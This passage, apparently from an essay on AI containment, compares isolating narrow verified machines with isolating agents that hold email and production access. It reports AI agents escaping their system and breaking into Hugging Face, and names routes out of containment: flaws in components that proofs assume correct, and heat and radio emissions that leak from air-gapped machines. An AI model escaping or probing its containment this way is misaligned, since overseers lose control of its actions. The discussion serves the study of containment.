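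The two sides are partly discussing different systems. The case for isolation is strongest for a machine that runs a small verified monitor and answers narrow questions, and weakest for an agent with email, a package server and access to production systems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from the second kind of system, so their escape is little evidence of how well the first kind would contain an agent.

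Even for the narrow machine, the guarantee depends on assumptions that a more capable AI is better equipped to test. For example, the flaw in seL4's cache maintenance was in a part that the proofs assumed to be correct. Physical effects can also help an attacker. A computer gives off heat and radio waves that depend on what it is calculating, as ClawGuard's receivers showed, so a machine with no network cable still affects its surroundings. Shielding and distance can weaken these effects, but engineers can apply them only to effects they have thought of.
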